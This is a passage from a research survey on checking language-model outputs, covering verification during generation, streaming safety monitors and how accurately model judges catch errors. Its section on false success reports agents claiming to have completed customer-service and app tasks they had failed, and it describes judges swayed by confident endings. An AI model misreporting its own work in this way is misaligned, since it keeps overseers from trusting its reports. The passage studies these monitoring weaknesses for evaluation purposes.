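| Very large logic puzzles | 79.2% | 97.4% | 99.5% | 145% | 117% |
| Mazes | 88.5% | 88.8% | 97.9% | 100% | 133% |
| Map questions | 74.7% | 74.8% | 85.3% | 100% | 154% |
| Writing code in Lean | 56.1% | 64.0% | 76.5% | 216% | 226% |
| Writing specifications in Lean | 25.4% | 33.3% | 42.3% | 270% | 279% |

The nine-point gap in favor of checking early on mazes reflects what each check could examine at least as much as when it ran, and the same is probably true of the map questions. The late check on mazes seems to have rejected almost nothing, since accuracy barely rose above the unchecked level and token use stayed at 100% whether the model was allowed two attempts or four. It examined only the final answer, which is one of four letters, while the check during generation received each move and could test it for walls, wrong positions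 and miscounted turns. A late check that extracted the same moves from the finished reasoning could have found the same mistakes.

In Game of 24, the task is to combine four numbers into an expression that equals 24. It gives a cleaner comparison because both versions test a complete expression by the same rules. Accuracy was identical, and the early check used about a third fewer tokens. This saving may come more from stopping once the answer is found than from catching errors, because models often keep reasoning past that point. In a separate test on this game, the researchers stopped the model once it had repeated the same expression a set number of times, without checking whether the expression was right. This cut tokens by 32% with no loss of accuracy.

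The early check was 12.5 points better for programs in Lean, a language whose compiler rejects many mistakes. For these programs, interwhen passes the compiler's error messages to the model and allows several corrections within each attempt. Bhat and colleagues describe the late version only as running the model again until an answer passes, so feedback and the number of corrections may explain some of the difference. Feedback can have a large effect, as on mazes, where the first message raised the probability the model assigned to the right option from 0.40 to 0.88.

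The experiment that produced interwhen's most striking result did not compare it with checking after generation. On simulated customer requests to a telephone company, the success rate of a Qwen3-30B agent rose from 32.2% to 87.7%, but most of the improvement depended on having better rules. Rules taken from the company's written policy raised the rate only to 42.1%. It reached 71.1% after the researchers studied ten practice tasks and added rules that the benchmark enforced but the policy left out or misstated. The rest of the gain came from checking that the agent had done everything the customer asked for.

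### How often to check

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, varied how often a single checker runs during generation. A generator writes several continuations of a mathematical solution, and a second model scores them so the system can drop the weaker ones. The researchers scored the continuations after every step or only after every second, third or fourth step, and compared the results at equal amounts of computation. Scoring only complete solutions is the extreme case of this method.

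More frequent checking was not always better. With a strong generator, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scoring every third step reached about 88% accuracy on 500 problems, while scoring every step needed roughly four times the computation to reach 87.5%. Llama 3.2 3B, a weaker model without special training in mathematics, did best on the same problems with a check at every step. On harder competition problems, less frequent checks tended to work better for all the models, given enough computation. Chen and colleagues then adjusted the interval to the problem and the available computation, which improved accuracy by up to 3.1% over checking every step and up to 3.6% over checking only at the end. These modest gains came from a checker that ranks alternatives rather than one that explains errors.

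A simple calculation helps explain why weak generators gain more from checking during generation. Suppose a solution has 50 steps, any error spoils the result, and a perfect checker is available. If each step is right 98% of the time, a complete solution is right 36% of the time. A system that checks only at the end and starts again after each failure will write about 137 steps on average, while one that checks and repairs each step will write about 51. If each step is right only 90% of the time, the figures are about 9,700 and 56. Real checkers use compute and make mistakes, so checking a reliable generator at every step can easily waste more work than it saves. *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (2026) notes that earlier work had no rigorous theory of how often to check in a given situation.

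### Preventing errors before generation

Shrivastava and Dharmala report a much larger gain for COVE, the Infosys system, with accuracy rising from 45.2% to 82.1% across 1,020 text examples. But no part of COVE checks text during generation, so this gain is not evidence for online verification. The component with the largest effect improves the prompt. For example, COVE expands a bare request for the details of an invoice by adding a list of the fields to return, a standard format and a worked example. On prompts whose outputs other software could not read, improving the prompt raised the share of readable outputs from zero to 100%. A developer might get much of the same benefit by writing a better prompt.

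The comparison is also weak. The baseline is a single unchecked answer from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Shrivastava and Dharmala ran each dataset once, tested no other model, and did not compare COVE with a judge. Their estimate that COVE saves 48% to 96% of tokens comes from a simulation of errors and retries.

In the paper's own results, checks that run after generation also appear to improve accuracy. Removing the prompt component lowered accuracy by 15.3 points, and removing the memory of past failures lowered it by 12.1. Removing the three components that examine finished outputs, one at a time, lowered it by 11.2, 8.7 and 5.4 points. These last three drops are hard to interpret, because a check that accepts or rejects an output without calling the model again leaves the output unchanged. Such a check should not affect how many answers are right unless the score leaves out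 rejected answers.

Shrivastava and Dharmala's account of COVE's first version, which they describe as a reactive verifier, is also inconsistent. They report an accuracy of 58.4% in their main table, 13.2 points above the baseline, but an improvement of 0% in their text. If the table is right, checking after generation produced more than a third of the total gain by itself.

### Stopping a streamed answer partway

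When people read text as a model writes it, a catch rate alone doesn't show whether warnings came early enough. In *StepSafe* (2026), for example, one safety model flagged 43.7% of unsafe runs by AI agents but only 24.4% in time.

Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, measured accuracy and delay for chat responses. They collected about 29,000 pairs of prompts and responses and labelled the harmful words in them. They then trained a monitor to score each token as it arrives and to predict whether the whole response would be harmful. The system stops the response once the monitor has flagged a set number of tokens.

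The largest version caught 97.2% of harmful responses and passed 97.7% of benign ones. On average, it needed only the first 18% of a harmful response. It stopped about half of the harmful responses within the first tenth of their length, and over 80% within the first three-tenths. Harmful responses in the dataset average about 416 words, so 18% is roughly 75 words, which a reader could already have seen unless the operator briefly delayed the output.

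Li and colleagues also ran ordinary detectors, trained on complete responses, both on the finished text and repeatedly during generation. This comes close to isolating the effect of timing, because the detector and the responses stay the same. For the largest detector, checking during generation raised the share of harmful responses caught from 92.3% to 98.4%, but lowered the share of harmless responses allowed through from 93.3% to 63.2%. A medium-sized detector already caught 98.3% of harmful responses when it read them in full. Checking during generation barely changed that figure, but the share of harmless responses it allowed through fell from 98.2% to 79.2%.

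One reason may be that a detector has little information besides the prompt at the start of a response. Nearly all the harmful responses in the dataset answered harmful prompts, but so did over a third of the benign ones, many of which were presumably refusals. A filter that ignored the responses and blocked every answer to a harmful prompt would catch 98.8% of harmful responses and pass 62.5% of benign ones, almost the same rates as the largest detector when it ran early. Repeated checks also give a detector many more chances to raise a false alarm.

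The specially trained monitor largely avoids this problem, but it still trades speed against accuracy. When Li and colleagues required ten flagged tokens to stop a response instead of one, the share of stops that were justified rose from about 84% to 98%, but the catch rate fell from about 99% to 91%. *Predict, Don't React* similarly requires two unsafe predictions in a row. Li and colleagues suggest a low threshold for services used by children and a higher one for customer service, where cutting off a harmless answer would annoy people. They caution that the monitor may miss kinds of harm missing from its training data.

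## How accurately models judge other models' outputs

A check can stop only the errors that its judge recognises, whether it runs during generation or afterwards. How many errors the judge recognises depends heavily on the question it has to answer. On some tasks, models from 2026 judge about as accurately as trained human reviewers, but on others they do little better than chance.

### Why agreement with people overstates skill

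Using models as judges became common after a 2023 study by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues. They showed GPT-4 pairs of answers to open-ended questions and asked which was better. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. Researchers still rely on figures like this. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026), for example, cites agreement of over 80% to justify using GPT-4o to judge whether responses are safe.

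Some of that agreement is luck. Two people who each say "good" nine times out of ten, without looking at anything, will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. A judge that approves everything has a κ of 0, however rare the errors are.

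Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared raw agreement with κ for 21 judges from nine companies, using about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, the set of conversational answers behind the 2023 result, the judges' raw agreement with human experts ranged from 79% to 85%, while κ ranged from 0.38 to 0.51. Every judge's score fell by between 33.8 and 41.3 points from raw agreement to κ.

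Chance explains only part of that drop. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge with the highest κ, had a raw agreement of 84.9%. MT-Bench allows three verdicts (the first answer, the second or a tie), and Norman and colleagues put chance agreement at about one in three. That would make κ 0.77, but they report 0.51. Ties probably account for most of the remaining drop. The raw figure leaves out every pair that the human experts called a tie, whereas κ seems to include them. The raw figure therefore doesn't measure whether a judge can tell when two answers are equally good.

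MT-Bench also hides large differences between judges. These appear on JudgeBench, whose 350 items have objectively correct answers.

| Judge | MT-Bench, raw agreement | MT-Bench, κ | JudgeBench, raw agreement | JudgeBench, κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 83.2% | 0.45 | 66.7% | 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 83.0% | 0.45 | 75.1% | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 83.6% | 0.46 | 81.2% | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 84.8% | 0.49 | 95.6% | 0.88 |
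| Qwen 3 8B (2025) | 81.0% | 0.41 | 64.5% | 0.29 |

Two years of progress at OpenAI raised κ by less than 0.01 on MT-Bench but nearly doubled it on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, so a developer who chose a judge by its agreement with people's preferences could easily pick one that is poor at recognising correct answers. These figures may understate the newer models' ability, because Norman and colleagues switched off or limited step-by-step reasoning wherever they could to keep the comparison even.

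Developers sometimes test a judge by running it again on the same items to see whether its verdicts change. But a badly biased judge can still give stable verdicts. In a study by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge, scoring 0.992 on a scale where 1 means identical verdicts every time. Yet when they showed it each MT-Bench pair in both orders, it favoured one position about 69% of the time, whereas an unbiased judge would have chosen each position equally often. On JudgeBench, swapping the answers changed 37% of its verdicts, compared with about 2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

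Earlier judges often preferred longer answers, but this bias has faded, at least on tests like MT-Bench, where the correlation between length and verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges.

### The tendency to accept wrong answers

Agreement figures also don't show whether a judge errs more by accepting bad output or by rejecting good output. Jain and colleagues at the National University of Singapore tested 14 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, as judges of feedback on student programs. Most accepted nearly all the valid feedback but typically missed more than three-quarters of the invalid feedback.

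Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest catch rate, 53.5%, but also the lowest pass rate, 83.8%. Its balanced accuracy was therefore about 69%, compared with roughly 60% for a typical judge in the study. For 26% of the invalid items, all 14 judges either accepted the item or failed to label it, and only 2% of the invalid items were rejected by all 14.

The set-up may have encouraged judges to accept the feedback. Each judge saw the assignment, the student's program, the test results and the feedback, which the instructions attributed to a teaching assistant. The judge also had to compare the student's program with a corrected version, but the model that generated the feedback had also written the corrected version, so the judge had no independent reference.

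A more general reason to expect leniency is also that a judge must find a fault to reject an answer, but can accept one because it found nothing wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of the automated checkers that developers use in training, and found that model judges lean towards accepting answers. In one of the studies, a judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of correct ones.

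Some judges accept answers with no content. Gupta and Joshi describe tests in which the "answer" was a stock opening phrase or a single symbol, such as a colon. On average, Llama 3 70B accepted 80.6% of these and Qwen2.5 72B accepted 66.8%. GPT-4o accepted 14.6%, and OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, accepted 6.0%.

Models are often lenient judges, but not always. AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematical solutions, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers in one test but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Researchers made the wrong answers by corrupting text, which may have made the errors easier to spot than natural mistakes.

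### Combining several judges

Jain and colleagues tried three ways of combining their 14 judges. They scored each method by how well it estimated the share of a generator's feedback that was valid. A method can do well on this measure while getting many individual verdicts wrong, if the mistakes cancel out.

Under a majority vote, feedback counts as valid if at least eight judges accept it. The worst single judge was off by 17.6 percentage points for one generator, and majority voting reduced the largest error only to 14.8 points. One cause was that 9.7% of verdicts were unusable, often because a judge had left out feedback or copied it incorrectly. Since the rule requires eight acceptances, each unusable verdict had the same effect as a rejection. The researchers repaired most of these verdicts by matching garbled text to the original, which cut the largest error to 4.8 points. The majority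 still caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback, because most of the judges were too lenient.

A minority veto rejects the feedback if at least four of the 14 judges object. Missing verdicts hardly affect it, since it counts only objections. The veto reduced the largest error to 2.8 points and had a pass rate of 95.5%. It raised the catch rate to 30.9%, but more than two-thirds of the invalid feedback still got through.

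A stricter veto would catch more errors but could also reject much of the valid feedback. If one objection were enough to reject feedback, the panel would catch about 74% of the invalid feedback, since no judge objected to the other 26%. But all 14 judges accepted only about 58% of the valid feedback, so the panel could wrongly reject up to about two-fifths of it. The best threshold depends on the judges and the task, and Jain and colleagues needed human labels to find theirs.

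The third method, a regression, corrects the estimate without changing the individual verdicts. It starts from the share of each generator's feedback that each judge accepts, which gives 196 figures for 14 generators and 14 judges. It then estimates the accuracy of each generator, and the pass rate and catch rate of each judge, that best fit those figures. Human labels for some generators keep the solution realistic.

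Without labels, the regression's largest error was 15.8 points. Labels for one generator made it about as good as the best vote, and labels for five reduced its largest error to 1.2 points. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, the research group's own summary of the project, estimates that those labels take about 200 person-hours to produce.

The figure of 1.2 points makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Human labels existed for only six generators, so using five for calibration left one for the test. The 1.2 is an average over the possible choices of test generator, whereas the veto's 2.8 is the worst result among all six. The regression also assumes that a judge's pass rate and catch rate are the same for every generator, which is the assumption that made Fiedler's correction go wrong.

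Combining small judges improved accuracy even less. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small models by giving them the correct answer to each question and asking whether another model's solution was right. The best judge was correct 89.55% of the time, and a vote among three of the best raised this by only 0.06 percentage points. Debate between judges lowered accuracy in every arrangement tested. Voting helps most when judges make different mistakes, but they often make the same ones.

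### Checking one specific requirement

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, found far higher accuracy on a different kind of question. Their benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 items, each containing an AI agent's work, one requirement, and a human label for whether the work meets it. Of these, 1,615 contain research reports, which average about 7,100 tokens. The other 843 contain coding trajectories, which are records of everything an agent wrote and did while working on software and average about 49,400 tokens.

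In an example based on a real item, a judge model checks whether an agent met a requirement not to quote or paraphrase its hidden instructions. Those instructions forbid the agent to reveal secret keys or mention the rule against revealing them. When a user asks the agent to paste a secret key from a file, it refuses, but explains that its workspace has a strict rule against exposing secrets. The judge wrongly passes the agent because it kept the key secret, which was good behaviour but not what the requirement covered.

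Of the 18 judges tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on research reports, with a balanced accuracy of 94.7%. GPT-5.4 did best on coding trajectories, with 89.4%. The human reference scores were 94.5% on research reports and 90.5% on coding trajectories.

Those human scores are averages of two groups, hired annotators and an internal team, who labelled every item separately. On coding trajectories, the hired annotators scored 94.8% and the internal team 86.2%, so GPT-5.4 beat the internal team by three points and trailed the hired annotators by more than five. The comparison slightly favours the human annotators. The two groups agreed on 90.4% of items, and the researchers rechecked only the rest. If both groups made the same mistake, their answer became the official one, and a judge that got the item right was marked wrong.

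These judges were sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient. On coding trajectories, GPT-5.4 was often too strict and treated optional steps as required, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were more lenient and sometimes overlooked a missing step. On research reports, GPT-5.4 was lenient and accepted partial reasoning or near matches, while Claude Opus 4.7 was strict about facts and formatting. A developer can't assume that a judge will have the same bias on a different task.

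How the developer uses the judge also matters. Peng and colleagues tested this with six models on a fifth of the benchmark:

- **Several requirements at once.** Asking a judge to check four or five requirements in one call lowered every model's score on coding trajectories, often by more than ten points. The effect on research reports was small and mixed.
- **Stricter instructions.** Telling the judge to accept only explicit and complete compliance raised the coding score of Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8 points but lowered that of Kimi K2.6 by 9.2.
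- **Repeated votes.** Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority helped, mainly on coding trajectories, but nearly all the gain came within three to five votes. More votes cannot correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

The coding part of this subset has only about 170 items, of which perhaps 30 fail their requirement, so small differences between these scores mean little.

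### Why the two studies differ so much

A typical judge in the Singapore study had a balanced accuracy of about 60%, while the best judges in RuVerBench reached 89% to 95%. The studies differ in several ways that might explain this gap. The proportion of bad outputs cannot explain it directly, because balanced accuracy counts accuracy on good outputs and accuracy on bad outputs equally.

| | Jain and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
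|---|---|---|
| Question for the judge | Is this feedback on a faulty program valid? | Does this output meet this one requirement? |
| Judges | Mostly from 2024 and 2025 | Mostly from 2026 |
| Items per call | All the feedback on a program | One requirement |
| Share of items that fail | About 7.5% | 61% of research items, 17% of coding items |
| Balanced accuracy | About 60% for a typical judge | 94.7% and 89.4% for the best judges |

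To judge feedback on a program, a model must work out what the student intended, what the code does, and whether the suggested change would fix it. Feedback can identify the right problem and still propose a fix that fails. Many RuVerBench items, by contrast, require the judge only to find a fact, a number or a heading in a long text. Scores fall when the judge must piece together evidence from a long series of actions. Qwen3.5-35B, for example, scored 89.3% on research reports but 70.8% on coding trajectories.

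The RuVerBench requirements are also unusually clear. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the original requirements because they were ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as a demand for the "most up-to-date" information with no date given. They also removed requirements that depended on personal preference or combined several independent conditions. Models will probably judge outputs less accurately when developers give them vaguer requirements.

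Judges have also improved. Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, scored 51.6% on the research reports, which is almost exactly chance. Qwen3.5-9B, a model of similar size from 2026, scored 88.1%. Part of that gap may be because only the Qwen model reasoned before giving its verdict. But the OpenAI models on JudgeBench also improved clearly between generations, even with reasoning off.

No model appears in both studies, so we cannot tell from the results how much each difference contributes. Running current models on the Singapore feedback, which is public, would help. Newer models are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because some of the strongest models of 2026 still perform near chance when the question is vague enough, as the research on judging proposals below shows.

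### What predicts whether a judge will be right

A model judges answers much more reliably when it can answer the question itself. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 160 finance questions written by professionals and 40 corrected mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered every question, and experts marked the 1,200 answers. Five of the models then judged the same answers.

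One question concerns the 2023 expense for a two-year telephone lease that starts on 1 April 2023. The customer pays $3,000 at the start, $9,000 a year later and $9,000 at the end. The accounting rules spread the $21,000 total evenly over the two years, so the expense for the nine months of 2023 is $7,875, although the customer pays only $3,000 that year. A judge model that treats payments as expenses would accept $3,000 and reject $7,875.

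In one test, GPT-4o answered each question itself and used its answer as a reference to choose between a correct and an incorrect response. Its agreement with the experts (κ) was 0.86 on questions it could answer correctly and 0.16 on those it could not. People most want a judge's help on questions where the generator is likely to fail, and a judge of similar ability will often fail on them too.

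A correct reference recovers much of the lost accuracy. Every judge agreed more closely with the experts when given a human-written reference. With that help, the small Qwen 2.5 7B could judge better than the much larger GPT-4o without a reference. A model-written reference also helps if someone has checked it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, agreement with the experts (κ) was 0.69 with a human-written reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's own verified answer and 0.46 with no reference.

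A wrong reference does more harm than no reference. When Krumdick and colleagues altered the human-written references to be wrong, κ fell to 0.21. Wrong references also occur in practice. The researchers checked the 40 GPT-4 answers that MT-Bench supplied as references for its mathematics and reasoning questions and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. The judges in this study date from 2024, so current models could answer more of the questions unaided, but there are still questions they cannot answer.

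Models can misjudge an answer even when they are given the correct one to compare it with. The small judges in *SLMJury* all had the correct answer, yet the best scored only 76% to 80% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, compared with 92% to 97% on mathematics. On mathematics, a one-word verdict was often at least as accurate as a reasoned one, because comparing two numbers takes little thought. Reasoning helped more on general questions, raising Qwen3-4B's accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, from 71% to 95%.

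A problem's difficulty and the generator's strength affect different kinds of judging mistake. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve more than 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and judge answers to them without reference answers. They measured a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it.

The judges accepted more of the correct answers on easier problems, but difficulty had no consistent effect on the share of wrong answers they caught. A likely reason is that a judge often solves the problem itself and rejects a correct answer when its own solution is wrong, which happens more often on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi report one case in which a judge rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter.

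The share of errors that judges caught depended mainly on the model that generated the output. Judges easily spotted the errors of weak models but had more trouble finding those of strong models. Gupta and Joshi cite a catch rate that fell from 68% to 17% as the generator became stronger. A drop that large could cancel most of the benefit of a better generator. For example, if the generator's error rate fell from 30% to 10% at the same time, the share of all outputs that were wrong but accepted would fall only from 9.6% to 8.3%.

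This may also help explain the Singapore results. The assignments were for high-school students, and about 92.5% of the feedback was valid, so the generators were strong for the task. Jain and colleagues found high pass rates and low catch rates, as expected with easy problems and strong generators. The same pattern means that a catch rate measured on one generator's errors may overstate how many of its successor's errors the judge will catch, unless the judge improves too.

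A stronger judge is not always worth its cost. Zhou and colleagues found that on problems of medium difficulty, judging improved steadily as the judge got better at solving the problems itself. On easy problems extra ability made little difference, and on hard ones the relationship was uneven. When the generator was strong, or the problems were very easy or very hard, using GPT-4o as the judge sometimes improved results no more than using the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, because neither helped much.

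The gains were larger with a weak generator. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o filter the answers of Gemma 2 9B and the larger Gemma 2 27B, which closed about three-quarters of the accuracy gap between them. A cheap generator with a good judge can therefore come close to the accuracy of a more expensive one, although the judge adds its own cost.

### Judging the quality of research

Some judgments, such as which of two research proposals is better, have no reference answer or clear requirement to check against. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which proposals experienced AI safety researchers would prefer.

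Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and the researchers scored them from one to five. Their estimated agreement was 53% at first, barely above the 50% expected by chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and found some real differences of opinion and some misreadings. After the discussions, agreement was 68% on the judgments in which they were strongly confident. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. Estimated human agreement on these pairs was 77%.

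Even in the clearest cases, Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, chose the preferred proposal only 60% of the time. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranked near the top on general tests of AI agents.

With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points. Fable 5 may therefore be only slightly better than chance, and the models are difficult to rank. Baig and colleagues estimated the human figure by simulating a comparison in which each proposal's score came from a randomly chosen researcher. A more common measure, which uses only pairs that another researcher had scored in full, gives 83% but covers just 50 of the 92.

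Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. When both answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each proposal addressed it, which may partly explain their difficulty. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with human researchers.

*Ideation Arena* (2026), a larger study, found similar performance. It collected more than 6,000 votes from 105 active researchers on research proposals. Fourteen AI judges matched the researchers' overall preferences between 59.5% and 72.6% of the time, and most scored in the low to middle 60s. They did worst on feasibility, where only three exceeded 60%.

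*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) seems to show the opposite. On ten pairs of AI-written research reports, a model judge matched individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts matched one another only 58% of the time. But a judge could get these results without having better taste than the experts. Suppose each expert sides with the majority 70% of the time, independently of the others. Two experts will then agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, while a judge that always sides with the majority will match an individual expert 70% of the time. The judge matched the majority on eight of the ten pairs, a good result on a very small sample. The experts were paid participants from an online platform who qualified through their degrees and fields. Unlike the researchers in *TASTE*, they had not discussed the reports with one another.

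## Errors the judge cannot see from what it is shown

The airline refund that existed only in the agent's message is one error a judge cannot see from what it is shown. An answer can also correctly quote a law that a newer one has replaced, and a doctor's note can leave out an allergy even if every sentence in it is accurate.

An error that leaves no trace in the judge's material looks the same as a correct output, so the judge rejects it only as often as it rejects correct outputs. Write k for coverage and a for the share of covered errors that the judge catches. With p for the pass rate, as before, the catch rate is

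c = ka + (1 − k)(1 − p).

If a judge could detect every error, and catches 90% of the errors it could detect, its overall catch rate is 90%. If it could detect only 60% of errors, its catch rate falls to about 56%, assuming it flags the remaining errors as rarely as it flags correct outputs (4% of the time). A better model mainly raises the catch rate on detectable errors, while raising the share of errors the judge could detect usually takes more evidence or a more thorough examination.

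*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists what a judge can't read from the supplied text, including files, database records, the results of running code and live web pages. *GroundEval* (2026) adds the less obvious case of an agent that reports that no review of an outage exists but never searched where the company keeps such reviews. The answer may be true, but a judge can't tell whether the agent had grounds for it without knowing where the agent should have looked.

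Sometimes the agent's tool calls give the judge enough evidence to catch an error. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent wrote in an email that it had attached a handbook. The judge could see the call that sent the email and correctly flagged the missing attachment.

### Agents that report success after failing

Advani uses the term "false success" for an agent's claim to have completed a task when it hasn't, and measures it in two sets of recorded runs. The first set contains 9,876 customer-service conversations from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which models from eight families help simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Code compares the final database with the correct one, so the verdict doesn't depend on what the agent said. By this test, 1,730 conversations failed.

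Advani then searched the agent's last message in each failed conversation for phrases from two lists. Phrases such as "successfully" or "has been" counted as a claim of success, while phrases such as "I cannot" or mentions of a transfer to a human counted as an honest failure. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases that matched both lists or neither. A human check confirmed 91.5% of 200 labels.

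False success made up 36% of failures and about 6% of all conversations. It ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often reasoned that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. It made up 45% of failures for the airline and 47% for the shop, but only 3% for the telephone company, where the simulated customer could observe the system's state independently. A second observer may discourage false claims, but the 3% is based on 15 cases in a single setting, and Advani does not claim that the observer caused the difference.

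The second set comes from AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps for email, payments, shopping and music. Some of these agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so their claims need no interpretation. Advani examined 1,879 failed runs by two agent designs that sometimes admitted failure, and found that the agent had reported success in 75.8% of them. The two designs reported success 2,014 times across all their runs, so about seven in ten of those reports were false. The agents ran on models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

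Advani compared ways of detecting false success by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Each judge gave a verdict and a confidence, which together make a score for how suspicious a run is. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine success. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, random guessing gives 0.5, and a detector that tends to rank genuine successes as more suspicious falls below 0.5. Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not depend on how common false successes are.

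On tau2-bench, Advani tried five judges with five prompts each. One prompt showed the whole conversation, one removed the agent's last message, one supplied a checklist, one showed only the customer's requests and the tool results, and one asked for a turn-by-turn review. The best score was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's last message removed. The other judges were GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, so newer models might do better.

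Gaps in the evidence don't fully explain these low scores, because the judges had much of what they needed and didn't use it well. Most of the prompts included the agent's tool calls and their results, where a missing refund would often be visible. Advani also gave three of the judges the benchmark's list of the actions the agent should have taken, and the best of the three still scored only 0.632.

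Confident language was one reason. Whatever the true outcome, judges rated conversations that ended with a claim of success as more complete than those that ended with an admission of failure, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. An admission of failure is good evidence of failure, but a claim of success is weak evidence that a success is real, because genuine successes tend to end with one too. Confident endings can't be the whole explanation, because removing the last message raised four judges' scores by less than 0.08 each and slightly lowered the fifth's.

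Simple classifiers did much better. They count words and word pairs, and learn from labelled examples which ones go with false success. The main one scored 0.83 on tasks absent from its training data. The classifiers had the advantage of labelled data from the same benchmark. Their scores fell to between 0.66 and 0.70 when Advani trained them on airline conversations and tested them on shop conversations, or the reverse. The simplest classifier recovered to 0.83 with 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting.

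Advani also reports that the classifier finds four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge when both flag the same share of runs. This comparison appears to be unfair, because the two seem to have been tested on sets with different shares of false successes. When each flagged 10% of runs, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and half of its flags were right, which implies that about 7% of the runs in its set were false successes. The judge found 13%, and 58% of its flags were right, which implies that about 45% of the runs in its set were. Even a perfect judge could find only about 22% of the false successes in that set by flagging 10% of the runs. This problem does not affect the difference in AUROC.

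The AppWorld results are not a real test of whether judges can catch false success, though they look even worse for judges. The best of nine combinations of judge and prompt scored 0.54, while a classifier scored 0.95. Every run had failed, and the task was to separate false reports of success from honest reports of failure. But Advani asked the judges whether the agent had completed its task. A perfect judge would have answered "no" every time, so its answers could not have separated the two groups. The agent's own report separates them without any classifier. An operator needs to know which reports of success are false, and this test contained no true reports of success for comparison.

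### Citations to outdated documents

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether judges notice that an answer cites a document after a newer one has replaced it. They used the numbered technical standards of the Internet Engineering Task Force, because the publisher keeps an exact list of which documents replace which. From each of 48 replacements, they made one wrong answer and matched it with three correct ones:

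- The wrong answer cites the old document for a date after its replacement.
- One correct answer cites the new document for the same date.
- Another cites the old document for a date before its replacement.
- The last cites a different old document, which a newer one has updated but not replaced.

The correct answers show which judges reject anything old. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 wrong citations, but it also rejected 43 of the 48 citations to documents that were still in force on the date in question.

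In the main test, the judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, but no sentence announcing the replacement. GPT-5.5 caught 46 of the 48 wrong citations, Gemini 3.1 Pro 43, Claude Opus 4.5 37 and Gemma 4 26B 31. Each judge also wrongly treated six to nine of the 48 updated documents as replaced, and all of these had nearly the same title as the newer document. The judges missed replacements more often when the title differed from the original's, and Gemma caught only two of 15 such cases. They seem to have treated resemblance between two documents as evidence that one replaced the other. That often works for these standards but might fail for contracts, where an amendment can look nothing like the original.

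When Shah and colleagues added a correct line about the document's status, three judges caught all 48 wrong citations and Gemma caught 47. A plain lookup in the same record also catches all 48, with no language model and no false alarms, so a judge given the complete record adds almost nothing on this question.

Real records have gaps, so the researchers removed half the replacements from theirs. The record then wrongly listed the old versions of those 24 documents as in force. The table shows how many of the 24 wrong citations each judge caught for each way the researchers presented the record.

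| Judge | Documents only | Record says "in force" | Record says "no replacement recorded" | Record labelled an unverified note | Record with a warning about gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. This happened again when the researchers removed a second random set of replacements. Most of the misses came without comment. The wording "no replacement recorded" was literally true, but it helped the judges catch few of the errors that the incomplete record had made them miss.

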